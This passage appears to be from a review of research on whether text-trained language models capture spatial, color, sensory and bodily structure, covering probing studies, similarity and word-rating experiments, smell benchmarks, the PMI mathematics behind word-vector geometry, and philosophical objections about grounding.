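Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing that information and watching the output. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this with two text-only models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They nudged each city's vector, step by step, to move the probe's reading toward or away from the city's true location. A separate classifier then tried to identify the country from the model's last layer. Nudges toward the true location made the classifier more accurate, nudges away made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference. When they pushed Tokyo toward Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

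Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo's own predictions by having it complete sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of". Eighty steps toward the truth raised accuracy by only 0.002, while eighty steps away lowered it by 0.50, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already using location about as much as it could.

The large drop could also come from general damage to the model's internal state. With a squared-error loss, one of the two losses used, each step is proportional to the current error, so steps shrink as the vector nears the target and grow as it moves away. The growing steps may push the vector into a state the model never normally reaches. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, but the paper reports that control only for the classifier.

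Gurnee and Tegmark's interventions were smaller and more specific. They found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activity tracks location, and switched them off one at a time. Switching off one neuron worsened the model's predictions most in passages about climate, often just before the code for a climate zone, while for another the effect was largest where the next word was usually "Europe". Together with the Tokyo experiment, this is fair evidence that models use information about location, but not that they use coordinates, because a model could store climate zones, continents and countries as labels.

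### Direction words on a grid

A model could learn from text that north is the opposite of south without learning which way north is. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a text-only model that is shown what a few direction words refer to can work out the others. They represented the world as a text grid of zeros with a single 1. A 1 in the middle of the top row, for instance, meant "north".

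The experiments used four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In the easier test, the prompt gave 20 labeled grids covering all the terms, followed by a new grid. GPT-3 named the position correctly 45 percent of the time for words like "left" and "top" and 43 percent for the eight compass directions. Every GPT-2 model did about as well as or worse than guessing among the terms. In the harder test, the prompt covered only one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to name directions it had not seen. GPT-3 got 30 percent right, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

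GPT-3 might have memorized similar grids from the web, so Patel and Pavlick repeated the test in rotated worlds. If east is called "north" in a rotated world, west must be called "south", because rotation preserves the relations between directions. Memorized answers would be wrong there. GPT-3 scored 29 percent in the rotated worlds and 8 percent when the labels were scrambled at random, which is good evidence that it had learned from text how directions relate to one another. But it could not combine them. After seeing only north, south, east and west, it named positions such as northeast correctly 12 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

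Model size clearly matters, but the study has no model between 1.5 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't show where the ability appears.

Patel and Pavlick ran the same kind of test on 367 named colors, each given as red, green and blue values. The prompt always included six basic colors. When the other examples came from one region of color space, such as shades of red, GPT-3 named colors outside that region with 23 percent accuracy, compared with 21 percent after rotation and 11 percent after scrambling. With examples drawn from the whole space, the figures were 42, 41 and 14 percent.

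The color results are less convincing than those for directions, because the scoring accepted "blue" for "navy blue". A model could earn credit by naming the nearest basic color in the prompt, which works equally well in a rotated world. When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, the score fell from 42 percent to 19 percent. The numbers representing the colors also supplied much of the geometry, as did the hex codes given to GPT-4.

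### Stored positions and spatial reasoning

Reno is northwest of San Diego, but most people think it is northeast, because Nevada is mostly east of California and people tend to judge cities by the states they are in. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 on 14 questions about the direction from one city to another, asking each model every question ten times. All three models scored above 85 percent on the seven questions where the positions of the states or countries were not misleading. On the seven where those positions were misleading, GPT-4 scored 33 percent, GPT-3.5 scored 16 percent and Llama-2 scored 7 percent.

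GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but still got the direction between them wrong, so the error was in its reasoning rather than its stored geometry. The benchmark is small and the models are several generations old. Some of the misleading pairs are also difficult because the true direction is close to a cardinal one. Toronto, for example, is only 4 degrees off due east of Portland, and the models usually got the "east" part right.

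Geometry is harder to separate from reasoning in scenes. A grid with one marked cell is about the simplest scene possible, but a real scene has several objects and a viewpoint, and what is to the left of the lamp changes as the viewer walks around the room. Neither the grid experiments nor the city questions test this. If a text-only model answers a question about a scene wrongly, it may never have built the layout, or it may have built it and then misread it. In a vision-language model, the component that turns the image into vectors may also have lost the positions. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher would need to probe for the objects' positions on the questions the model gets wrong. If the positions are readable there, the problem is more likely to be in the reasoning.

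### Model distances and human maps

A probe is fitted to the coordinates it is supposed to find, so its success is weaker evidence of a map than a match, without any fitting, between distances in the model and real distances. Chen and colleagues also tested for such a match, using representational similarity analysis on 100 countries. Distances between the models' vectors had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.20 to 0.21 with distances on the globe, slightly below the correlations for colors in BERT and ELECTRA.

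Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggest one reason. The largest directions of variation among Llama-2's place vectors separated types of place, such as cities and landmarks, rather than north from south. This isn't necessarily a defect, because a person asked what is most like the Golden Gate Bridge might well choose the Brooklyn Bridge over San Francisco.

A perfect match with the globe wouldn't show that a model has a human-like map, because people's mental maps have systematic errors. A model that followed the true coordinates exactly would disagree with most people about Reno's location. To show that a model's map is human-like, researchers would have to compare its distances with people's judgments and check whether the two share errors that the true map doesn't explain. Fulman and colleagues found shared errors in a handful of answers. Louwerse and Zwaan's student maps allow a fuller comparison,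 but with newspaper word statistics rather than a language model's internal states.

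## Which sensory and bodily features of concepts does text carry, and which does it miss?

Text sometimes gives coordinates for colors and cities, as hex codes or as latitudes and longitudes, but ordinary writing has no such numbers for the taste of quinine or the effort of a push-up. Researchers have tested models on these other experiences in two ways. Some ask the model how similar two stimuli are, such as two notes or two flavors. Others give it a word and ask how strongly people experience the concept through a certain sense or part of the body. Models do very well on some of the similarity tests and noticeably worse on the word ratings.

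### Similarity judgments in six senses

Marjieh and colleagues ran the broadest similarity test, using GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, they gave three human ratings as examples, then described two stimuli and asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 1. They averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

| Sense | What people judged | Description given to the model | Correlation (model) |
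|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | frequency in hertz | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 pure tones | decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Color | 14 colors | hex code | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | phonetic symbol | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavors | name | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | name | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

These figures come from the 2023 manuscript, and the 0.84 given earlier for color comes from the 2024 version. The colors are the same 14 that Ekman used in 1954. The researchers calculated the loudness and taste similarities from how often people mistook one stimulus for another. Only the pitch and consonant ratings were new, so the models can't have memorized those.

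The three high correlations are all for senses where the prompt gave a physical measurement. Eight tones that differ only in decibels lie on a line, and the difference in decibels between two tones predicts fairly well which pairs people confuse. When the model had only a name, such as "oboe" or "quinine", the correlation was about half that for pitch. The table therefore doesn't show that text carries more about hearing than about taste.

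Noise in the human data also matters. When Marjieh and colleagues split their raters in half, the two halves correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than both figures, and they describe its performance as on par with people's. That is generous, because each half contains only half the raters, while the model's ratings go up against the average of everyone. If r is the correlation between halves, a perfect predictor of the average could reach about

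ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

This gives 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants. GPT-4 is close to the ceiling for pitch but well short of it for consonants.

The models' pitch ratings also reflect octaves. Western listeners tend to hear notes an octave apart, where one frequency is double the other, as especially alike. Marjieh and colleagues averaged the models' ratings over all pairs separated by the same number of semitones. Similarity fell as the gap widened but jumped at 12 semitones, which is an octave. Multidimensional scaling turned these averages into a spiral with one turn per octave, a well-known picture of how people perceive pitch. The example they show comes from GPT-3, which had no image training. However, the averaging gives every pair with the same gap the same similarity, so the spiral mostly reflects the single fact that notes an octave apart sound alike. That fact is in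 any music theory book, and a model can recognize an octave by dividing one frequency by the other. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when asked to explain its ratings.

GPT-4 beat the average of the two older models by similar amounts for color (0.15), pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). Its image training ought to have helped with color more than with pitch. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that better training on text drove the improvement. Images could still have contributed to the color gain, but these results can be explained without them.

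They also tested whether the language of the question matters. GPT-4 was given the hex codes of 330 standard colors and chose a name for each from a list of 15, once in English and once in Russian. In the human version, 103 people in Britain and 51 native Russian speakers named the actual colors. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 used *siniy* for 18 colors and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for the Russian speakers. The codes were identical in both languages, so the model must have learned from its training where the boundaries between color names fall in each language.

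GPT-4's color boundaries did not exactly match people's, though. The researchers measured agreement with an adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two sets of names group the colors no more similarly than chance and 1 when the groups are identical. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against people in English and 0.54 in Russian. By comparison, the British participants scored 0.73 to 0.75 against an earlier laboratory study of American English. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", applying it to 46 colors, while people applied it to 15.

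### How strongly people experience a word

Psychologists also ask people to rate single words, and call the average ratings norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated 39,707 words from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience each one through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The senses are the usual five plus interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, such as hunger or a racing heart. The body parts are the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

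Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 words that appear in both the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on text and images. The 18 dimensions were seven from Glasgow, which the researchers call non-sensorimotor, and Lancaster's six senses and five body parts. The Lancaster questions kept producing replies that the model had no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

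GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions of the hand or arm. Xu and colleagues also tested whether models agree with individual people as well as people agree with each other. They correlated ratings between many pairs of people and between each model and each person, then counted the dimensions on which the model's agreement was not significantly lower.

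| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM 2 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 non-sensorimotor | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| 6 sensory | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| 5 motor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The decline is large, and it is more convincing because the test was lenient in two ways. First, a model only had to match a person as well as another person does, which is an easy standard. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, a predictor that always gave the true group average would correlate with each of them at about 0.7. Second, Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow dimension but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part. Smaller samples make a shortfall harder to detect, so models should have passed more easily on the senses and body parts.

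Xu and colleagues used RSA to test whether models and people arrange the words alike, which dimension-by-dimension correlations don't show. They treated each word's ratings as a vector, such as six numbers for the six senses, and compared each model with each person. The decline is less regular in this analysis, and only the weakness on motor features is common to the OpenAI and Google models. For the two OpenAI models, sensory geometry matched people's almost as well as non-sensorimotor geometry did, with an average gap of about 0.02, while the match for motor geometry was lower by about 0.21. For the two Google models, the sensory and motor matches were both more than 0.2 below the non-sensorimotor match and did not differ significantly from each other.

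Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movements than about sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. A more mundane possibility is that people saw a picture of the five body parts before rating, while the researchers had to describe it to the models in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, a 2025 study by Conde, González and colleagues, left out the body-part ratings for this reason.

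A check in Xu and colleagues' paper also suggests that GPT-4 captures more about action than its hand and arm score indicates. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 with people's on a separate set of norms for how graspable things are. Those norms cover different words, but graspability is also a much clearer thing to rate than how much one experiences a word by acting with the hand.

### Did training on images help?

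Xu and colleagues looked for an effect of image training by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. For each of the 18 dimensions, they calculated two quantities:

- visual association: the size of the correlation between people's ratings on that dimension and their ratings for vision
- gain: z(model with images) − z(text-only model), where z is a transformed model–human correlation that gives more weight to changes near 1

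If images help, the gains should be largest on dimensions with strong visual associations, such as imageability (0.69) and concreteness (0.62), rather than on taste or the torso, where the association is near zero. Both pairs of models showed this pattern. Visual association accounted for 70 percent of the variation in gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (R² = 0.70) and 26 percent from PaLM 2 to Gemini (R² = 0.26).

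This shows where the newer models improved, but not why. As in the color-matching test, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its exposure to images. GPT-3.5 may have had the most room to improve on dimensions related to vision. Its correlation with people was already 0.90 for pleasantness but only 0.71 for concreteness, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 on both. Each regression has only 18 points, so a few such cases can have a large influence.

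Other results make the image explanation less likely. Xu and colleagues report that the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. Conde and colleagues tested eight models on the Glasgow norms and the six senses, and the models that accept images did no better on vision than the others. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of image training, because the models also differ in other ways.

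### Perceptual strength, touch and newer models

In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated the six-sense ratings with 3,611 Lancaster words and later OpenAI models. They asked for each word's ratings ten times, using the instructions given to people. They estimated human agreement by repeatedly drawing two groups of ten raters and correlating the groups' averages. The last column below is approximate because it applies the ceiling formula from the pitch example to their figures.

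| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Ten people with ten others | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

GPT-4 is about as close to people as one group of ten people is to another, and Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between these two levels of agreement for taste, smell and vision. A gap of at least 0.2 below the ceiling remains in every sense. GPT-4o can handle audio and video as well as images, yet it did worse than GPT-4 on vision and touch. Its successes also extend to senses for which it had no data, since OpenAI did not train it on smells or on feelings inside the body.

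The correlations for taste and smell need some care because most words have nothing to do with either sense, so their ratings crowd together near zero. This makes Spearman's rank correlation depend heavily on small differences, such as whether a word averaged 0.1 or 0.2. Conde and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation, which gives more weight to the few words with high ratings, was considerably higher for these two senses. Some models still fail on obvious cases. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but the smaller Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01.

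The ratings depend a good deal on how a model uses the scale, which a little training can correct. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* For words outside this set, the RSA correlation between the model's rating geometry and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. When they instead trained the model only on Dutch sensory ratings, the correlation for English motor ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the training included no motor ratings.

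Training on a few thousand ratings probably taught the model which of its existing knowledge to use, much as fitting a linear probe does, because so few ratings can't teach it what thousands of other things feel like. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the improved score no longer measures what text alone provides.

The vectors of older text-trained models also contain some of this information. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted the 11 Lancaster ratings from three kinds of word vectors. Their predictors' squared error on unseen words was 29 to 46 percent lower than that of always guessing the average rating. The errors were especially small for taste and smell, but nearly every rating for those senses is close to zero, so almost any predictor would have small errors. The small errors are therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation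 that text captures taste and smell well.

Work on newer models suggests that scale improves agreement with people more on the sensory content of concepts than on their motor content. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of abstract concepts, reports that sensory agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.81 between the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, while motor agreement fell from 0.54 to 0.38. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, scored only 0.12 on motor content, so the weakness that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 models is still present. But a lack of text about movement can't easily explain why Gemini scored lower than the smaller Qwen3 model. Gemini may be interpreting the question differently than people do.

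### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Taken at face value, one set of results shows that a model can reconstruct the pitch spiral from text, and the other shows that models represent the senses poorly. These results are compatible because the tasks require different knowledge. Judging two notes requires knowledge of how a small set of notes relate to each other, and people have written a great deal about musical intervals. To rate "clothier" for touch, a model has to compare the word with thousands of unrelated words on a single scale and determine which of its associations count.

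Lee and colleagues list errors that show how that decision goes wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated "clothier" high for touch, and GPT-4o's explanation was that clothiers work with fabrics. They rated "nostril" high for smell, although people don't usually perceive a nostril by smelling it. They gave "vineyard" high or moderate ratings for smell, taste and touch as well as vision, while people rated it mainly visual. In these cases the models' ratings reflect the senses associated with a topic, without separating how people experience the thing itself from how they experience what is around it. The models also rated "saline", which is salty, much higher for taste than people did, presumably because most people know saline from hospitals.

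Some differences between models and people are not model errors. Vineyards do have a smell, for example, and Lee and colleagues suggest that people may overlook weaker senses because vision dominates. But the test is whether a model shares human judgments, and a model that captures sensory features people overlook still arranges its concepts differently from people.

The prompts also differed, because Xu and colleagues supplied no worked examples or measurements. Marjieh and colleagues gave the model only names for taste and timbre, and the correlations were in the same range as many of the strength ratings. The choice of task therefore explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

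### Smell

Smell is a useful test because researchers have tried both tasks. Majid writes in *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology* that English has few words for odors and its speakers seldom talk about them, though many other languages have large smell vocabularies.

In *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the names of 160 odorants, mostly chemicals, and asked it to rate the similarity of all 12,720 pairs. They compared the results with data from 1985, when a panel of more than 100 people rated how well each of 146 descriptors fitted each odor. The distances from the model's ratings and from the human data had a correlation of 0.33. When the researchers instead had the model describe each odor and measured the distances between the descriptions, the correlation was at most 0.35. GPT-4o-mini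 got well-known cases right, such as that isoamyl acetate smells of bananas and isovaleric acid of sweaty socks.

In Lee and colleagues' study, the same model rated how strongly people experience words through smell, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.45. The items and measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but the similarity task is clearly not easier for smell. Comparing stimuli within one sense is easy for a model only when it has a measurement to work from or people have written about how the stimuli relate. Writers often mention that coffee smells, but they seldom compare the smells of different chemicals.

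Stronger models have the same difficulty. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 percent overall. The best models' ratings correlated with people's at about 0.60 for pleasantness, 0.55 for intensity, and 0.35 for how similar two mixtures smell. When comparing mixtures, the models relied on how many molecules the two had in common. They were right about 85 percent of the time when similar-smelling mixtures shared many molecules and almost never when they shared few.

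Every configuration did better when the questions named the chemicals than when they gave the molecular structure in a standard notation, by about 7 percentage points on average. Makri and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on what people have written about a named substance. This explanation fits the weaker models best. Without the names, Llama 3.3 fell from 52.7 to 33.8 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 62.0 to 59.6. A strong model may work out the smell from the structure, or it may recognize the molecule from its notation and recall what people have written about it.

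## Why would text carry the structure of perception, and is structure enough for meaning?

People tend to mention things in the contexts where they encounter them. Sunsets, rust and autumn leaves come in reds and oranges, so "red" and "orange" appear in similar passages, and a program that only counts words can detect that they are related. According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. This makes it plausible that text contains some information about color, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect word counts to produce something as specific as a color wheel.

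### From word counts to distances

The simplest case is word2vec, an early program that learns one fixed vector per word. It is trained to tell real pairs of a word and a nearby word from random pairs, with k random pairs for every real one. It learns a vector w for each word and a vector c for each nearby word. The larger the inner product x = w·c, the higher the probability it assigns to the pair being real.

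Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which value of x is best. Let #(w,c) be the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs containing each word, and N the total number of pairs. The part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · [#(w) · #(c) / N] · log σ(−x)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The first term pushes x up for every real occurrence, and the second pushes it down for every random one. The two balance when

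x = log [#(w,c) · N / (#(w) · #(c))] − log k

The first part of this is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, log[P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))]. It is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. PMI divides by how common each word is, so "red" doesn't end up close to everything just because people write it a lot.

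The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every inner product to take its best value. With fewer dimensions, the model fits frequent pairs more accurately at the expense of rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with k = 1, the objective was 31 percent off its best possible value with 100 dimensions and 7 percent off with 1,000.

Inner products also determine distances. If each word has the same vector in both roles, then

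‖a − b‖² = a·a + b·b − 2a·b

A constant added to every inner product, such as −log k, cancels out, so words with a high PMI end up close together. If people mention two colors together less often the more different they look, then colors that look more different will have vectors that are farther apart.

Here are invented counts for four color words, including how often each word occurs near another use of itself.

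| | red | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| yellow | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| green | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| blue | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Each row adds up to 90 and the table to 360, so if the words co-occurred by chance, every cell would be expected to hold 90 × 90 / 360 = 22.5. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is log(40/22.5) = 0.83 for a word with itself, −0.17 for neighbors on the color wheel such as red and yellow, and −1.17 for opposites such as red and green. The squared distance between neighbors is 0.83 + 0.83 + 2 × 0.17 = 2, and between opposites it is 0.83 + 0.83 + 2 × 1.17 = 4. The distances are therefore 1.41 and 2, which are the side and diagonal of a square. The calculation uses only counts, and it places the four words at the corners of this square in the order of the color wheel.

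The ring disappears if the counts don't fall with distance. If "green" occurred near "red" as often as "yellow" does, all four words would be equally far apart. This is a risk because people often mention opposites together, as in "black and white". But actual word vectors depend on the whole vocabulary, not just on direct pairings, so "red" and "orange" can end up close without appearing in the same sentence if both occur near "sunset" and "rust".

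### Circles, curves and maps

Every entry in the example depends only on how many steps apart two colors are on the wheel. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and prove what it implies for any number n of evenly spaced words on a ring. If word i has position xᵢ, running from −1 to 1 around the ring, its vector is

√(2/n) · [a₁ cos(πxᵢ), a₁ sin(πxᵢ), a₂ cos(2πxᵢ), a₂ sin(2πxᵢ), …]

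The first two numbers trace a circle, and the later ones add faster and faster waves. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the slow waves are the largest. A plot of the two largest directions then shows a clean circle, and adding a third direction produces ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, similar mathematics gives an open curve. US states are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had to compute the answer numerically, and they found that the largest directions vary slowly across the map. These predictions agreed well with vectors from word-embedding models and large language models for months, years and states.

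Yes-or-no attributes produce a grid instead. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses word statistics to derive the well-known finding that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The four words form a parallelogram with one side for sex and one for royalty.

Word statistics can also reveal relations that nobody states directly. Karkada and colleagues took co-occurrence figures for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia and deleted every entry for two months occurring together. The resulting vectors still put the months in a circle in the right order (the researchers left out May, which has other meanings). This works because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words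 from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The missing month pairs matter less as the number of seasonal words increases.

Karkada and colleagues mention the color wheel as another ring but don't test it. Color words probably break the symmetry somewhat, because people talk more precisely about warm colors than cool ones.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) comes closest to a test. The researchers fed color names into one of OpenAI's text-embedding models and plotted the three largest directions of its 3,072-dimensional vectors. The names formed a loop in the order of the color wheel. But the researchers had first removed pale and very bright colors, names that didn't obviously refer to a color, and some other outliers. They also found it only "weakly plausible" that distances along the loop match distances in hue.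 The result is therefore stronger evidence for the order of the colors than for their spacing, and three directions out of 3,072 reveal little about overall distances. This makes the loop compatible with the low scores that Loyola and colleagues found when they compared whole vectors with human color space.

GPT-2 represents the years from 1900 to 1999 along a curve in almost perfect order, but later years are farther apart. The spacing fits a logarithmic scale of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, much better than a linear one. Presumably people write more about recent years and distinguish them more finely. If so, the geometry reflects how people write about time as well as time itself.

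These derivations apply only to word-embedding models, not to large language models, which predict the next word and take context into account. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that larger models also learn pairwise statistics first and then build on them, which would explain why the same shapes appear in both kinds of model.

### Color statistics in photographs

If the structure of color comes from co-occurrence, pictures should contain it even without words. Huh and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that were at most four pixels apart and calculated the PMI of each pair of colors. They treated each color as an arbitrary label, so the calculation couldn't use the fact that similar colors have similar numerical codes. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the PMI values into a three-dimensional map.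 For comparison, they made similar maps from the distances between 20 color words in two text-only models, RoBERTa and SimCSE.

The color maps from text and from photographs both roughly resemble CIELAB, but Huh and colleagues show this only in pictures and give no score. Abdou and colleagues measured the match for text models of the same generation and found it weak. The photographs support the claim better, though a rough visual match can't show whether the map captures human perception or just physical similarity. Neighboring pixels usually belong to the same surface and differ only in shading, so physically similar colors would occur together regardless of how people perceive them. Cameras are also designed around human color vision, so photographs may already reflect it.

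Huh and colleagues offer the experiment in support of their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models converge on one shared representation as they improve. Their argument assumes an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Two events then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so the PMI is the same in both, and models trained on either would learn the same inner products. Real words don't match pictures one to one, since "red" covers hundreds of shades. Text can preserve the layout of the named categories, but distinctions within a category survive only if people add words for them.

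### Judging scenes from their captions

People's judgments are one way to check how much similarity structure survives being put into words. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues had 63 people arrange 100 photographs of natural scenes on a screen so that similar scenes were close together. In a separate session at least a week before or after, the same people arranged 100 one-sentence captions of those scenes. The average distances for photographs and captions had a Spearman correlation of 0.78. The overlap was also significant when the researchers used only each person's first session, so it didn't depend on people remembering the photographs.

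The average correlation between one person's photographs and another person's captions was only 0.16. Averaging removes a lot of noise, since nobody can place 100 items precisely, but it also removes real differences between people. The scenes were chosen to be as varied as possible and included people, animals, rooms and landscapes. Agreement on such broad categories could account for much of the 0.78, as in the earlier example of fruits and tools.

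A bigger obstacle to applying this result to text-only models is that the people reading the captions could see. Someone who reads about a train in the countryside can imagine the scene and judge the imagined picture. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) instead gave captions to five language models trained only on text. The similarities between the models' caption vectors matched people's judgments of the images better than features from networks trained only on images did. So a text-only model can supply much of what a sighted reader knows about how the described things relate. But the captions still depended on vision, because people or vision-language models had looked at the images to write them.

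### What people leave unsaid

The PMI formula also suggests what text will fail to convey. If two words never occur together, their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg describe the common remedy of entering zero instead. Hardly anyone writes that drinking from a cup involves bending the elbow, because it is obvious. If a connection like this never appears in the text, it looks the same as no connection.

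The experiment with months shows that one such gap does little harm if other words supply the missing information. The time of year affects what people write about food, clothes, sports and weather. Serious gaps should occur where an entire aspect of experience has little effect on which words people choose. How a movement feels to the person making it seems to affect fewer words than the time of year does, which fits the models' weak agreement with people on motor features.

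Fine visual detail should also be hard to learn from text. Huh and colleagues suggest that representations learned from two kinds of data can match only to the extent that the data share information, and they doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. But some visual information is missing from text only because writers left out details they could have described. Bavaresco and colleagues compared the usual human-written captions, which average 11 words, with machine-written ones of about 28 to 37 words. The longer captions contained more visual information and better predicted the brain responses of people looking at the images. The machine-written captions were also more fluent, though, and even short ones did slightly better than the human ones.

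### Newman's objection

Even if a text-only model's distances between colors matched people's perfectly, the model might not have the concept of red. One reason for doubt is that structure may be too easy to find. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science can tell us only about the structure of the world, and the mathematician Max Newman replied the following year that this would be almost no knowledge at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Newman's point is that any collection of things can have any given structure as long as there are enough of them. In set theory, a relation is just a set of pairs, so we can define one on any twelve unrelated objects by picking twelve pairs that link them in a ring. Learning that some relation arranges the objects in a ring therefore tells us only that there are twelve of them.

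One reply to Newman's objection is that only some relations count, such as natural ones or ones that make a causal difference. Research on concept geometry applies a similar restriction, because it compares a particular distance between a model's vectors with the similarity that people judge between concepts. Neither measure is chosen to produce a match, and random vectors would not produce one. But researchers usually have some freedom to choose the layer, the distance measure, the directions to plot and the items to leave out. The more of these they choose after seeing the results, the more Newman's objection applies.

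*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes this trivial kind of structural knowledge from a more substantial kind, in which we learn how things are related but not which things they are. The same limitation applies to concept geometry, even when the match is genuine. An even ring of twelve points could represent the months or the twelve notes of the octave. Even if we know the points are months, the ring can't show which one is January, just as an even color ring can't show which point is red. Still, the structure rules out all but 24 of the roughly 479 million ways to label the points with months.

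### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a different reason for doubt, in a thought experiment retold in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025). Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns over time which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. Its answers seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut in connection with the signal "coconut" and has no way to connect the two. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

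The argument updates the philosopher Stevan Harnad's grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a machine can be about anything outside it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the same problem applies to text-only models. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this version the vector grounding problem because these models compute with vectors instead of symbols.

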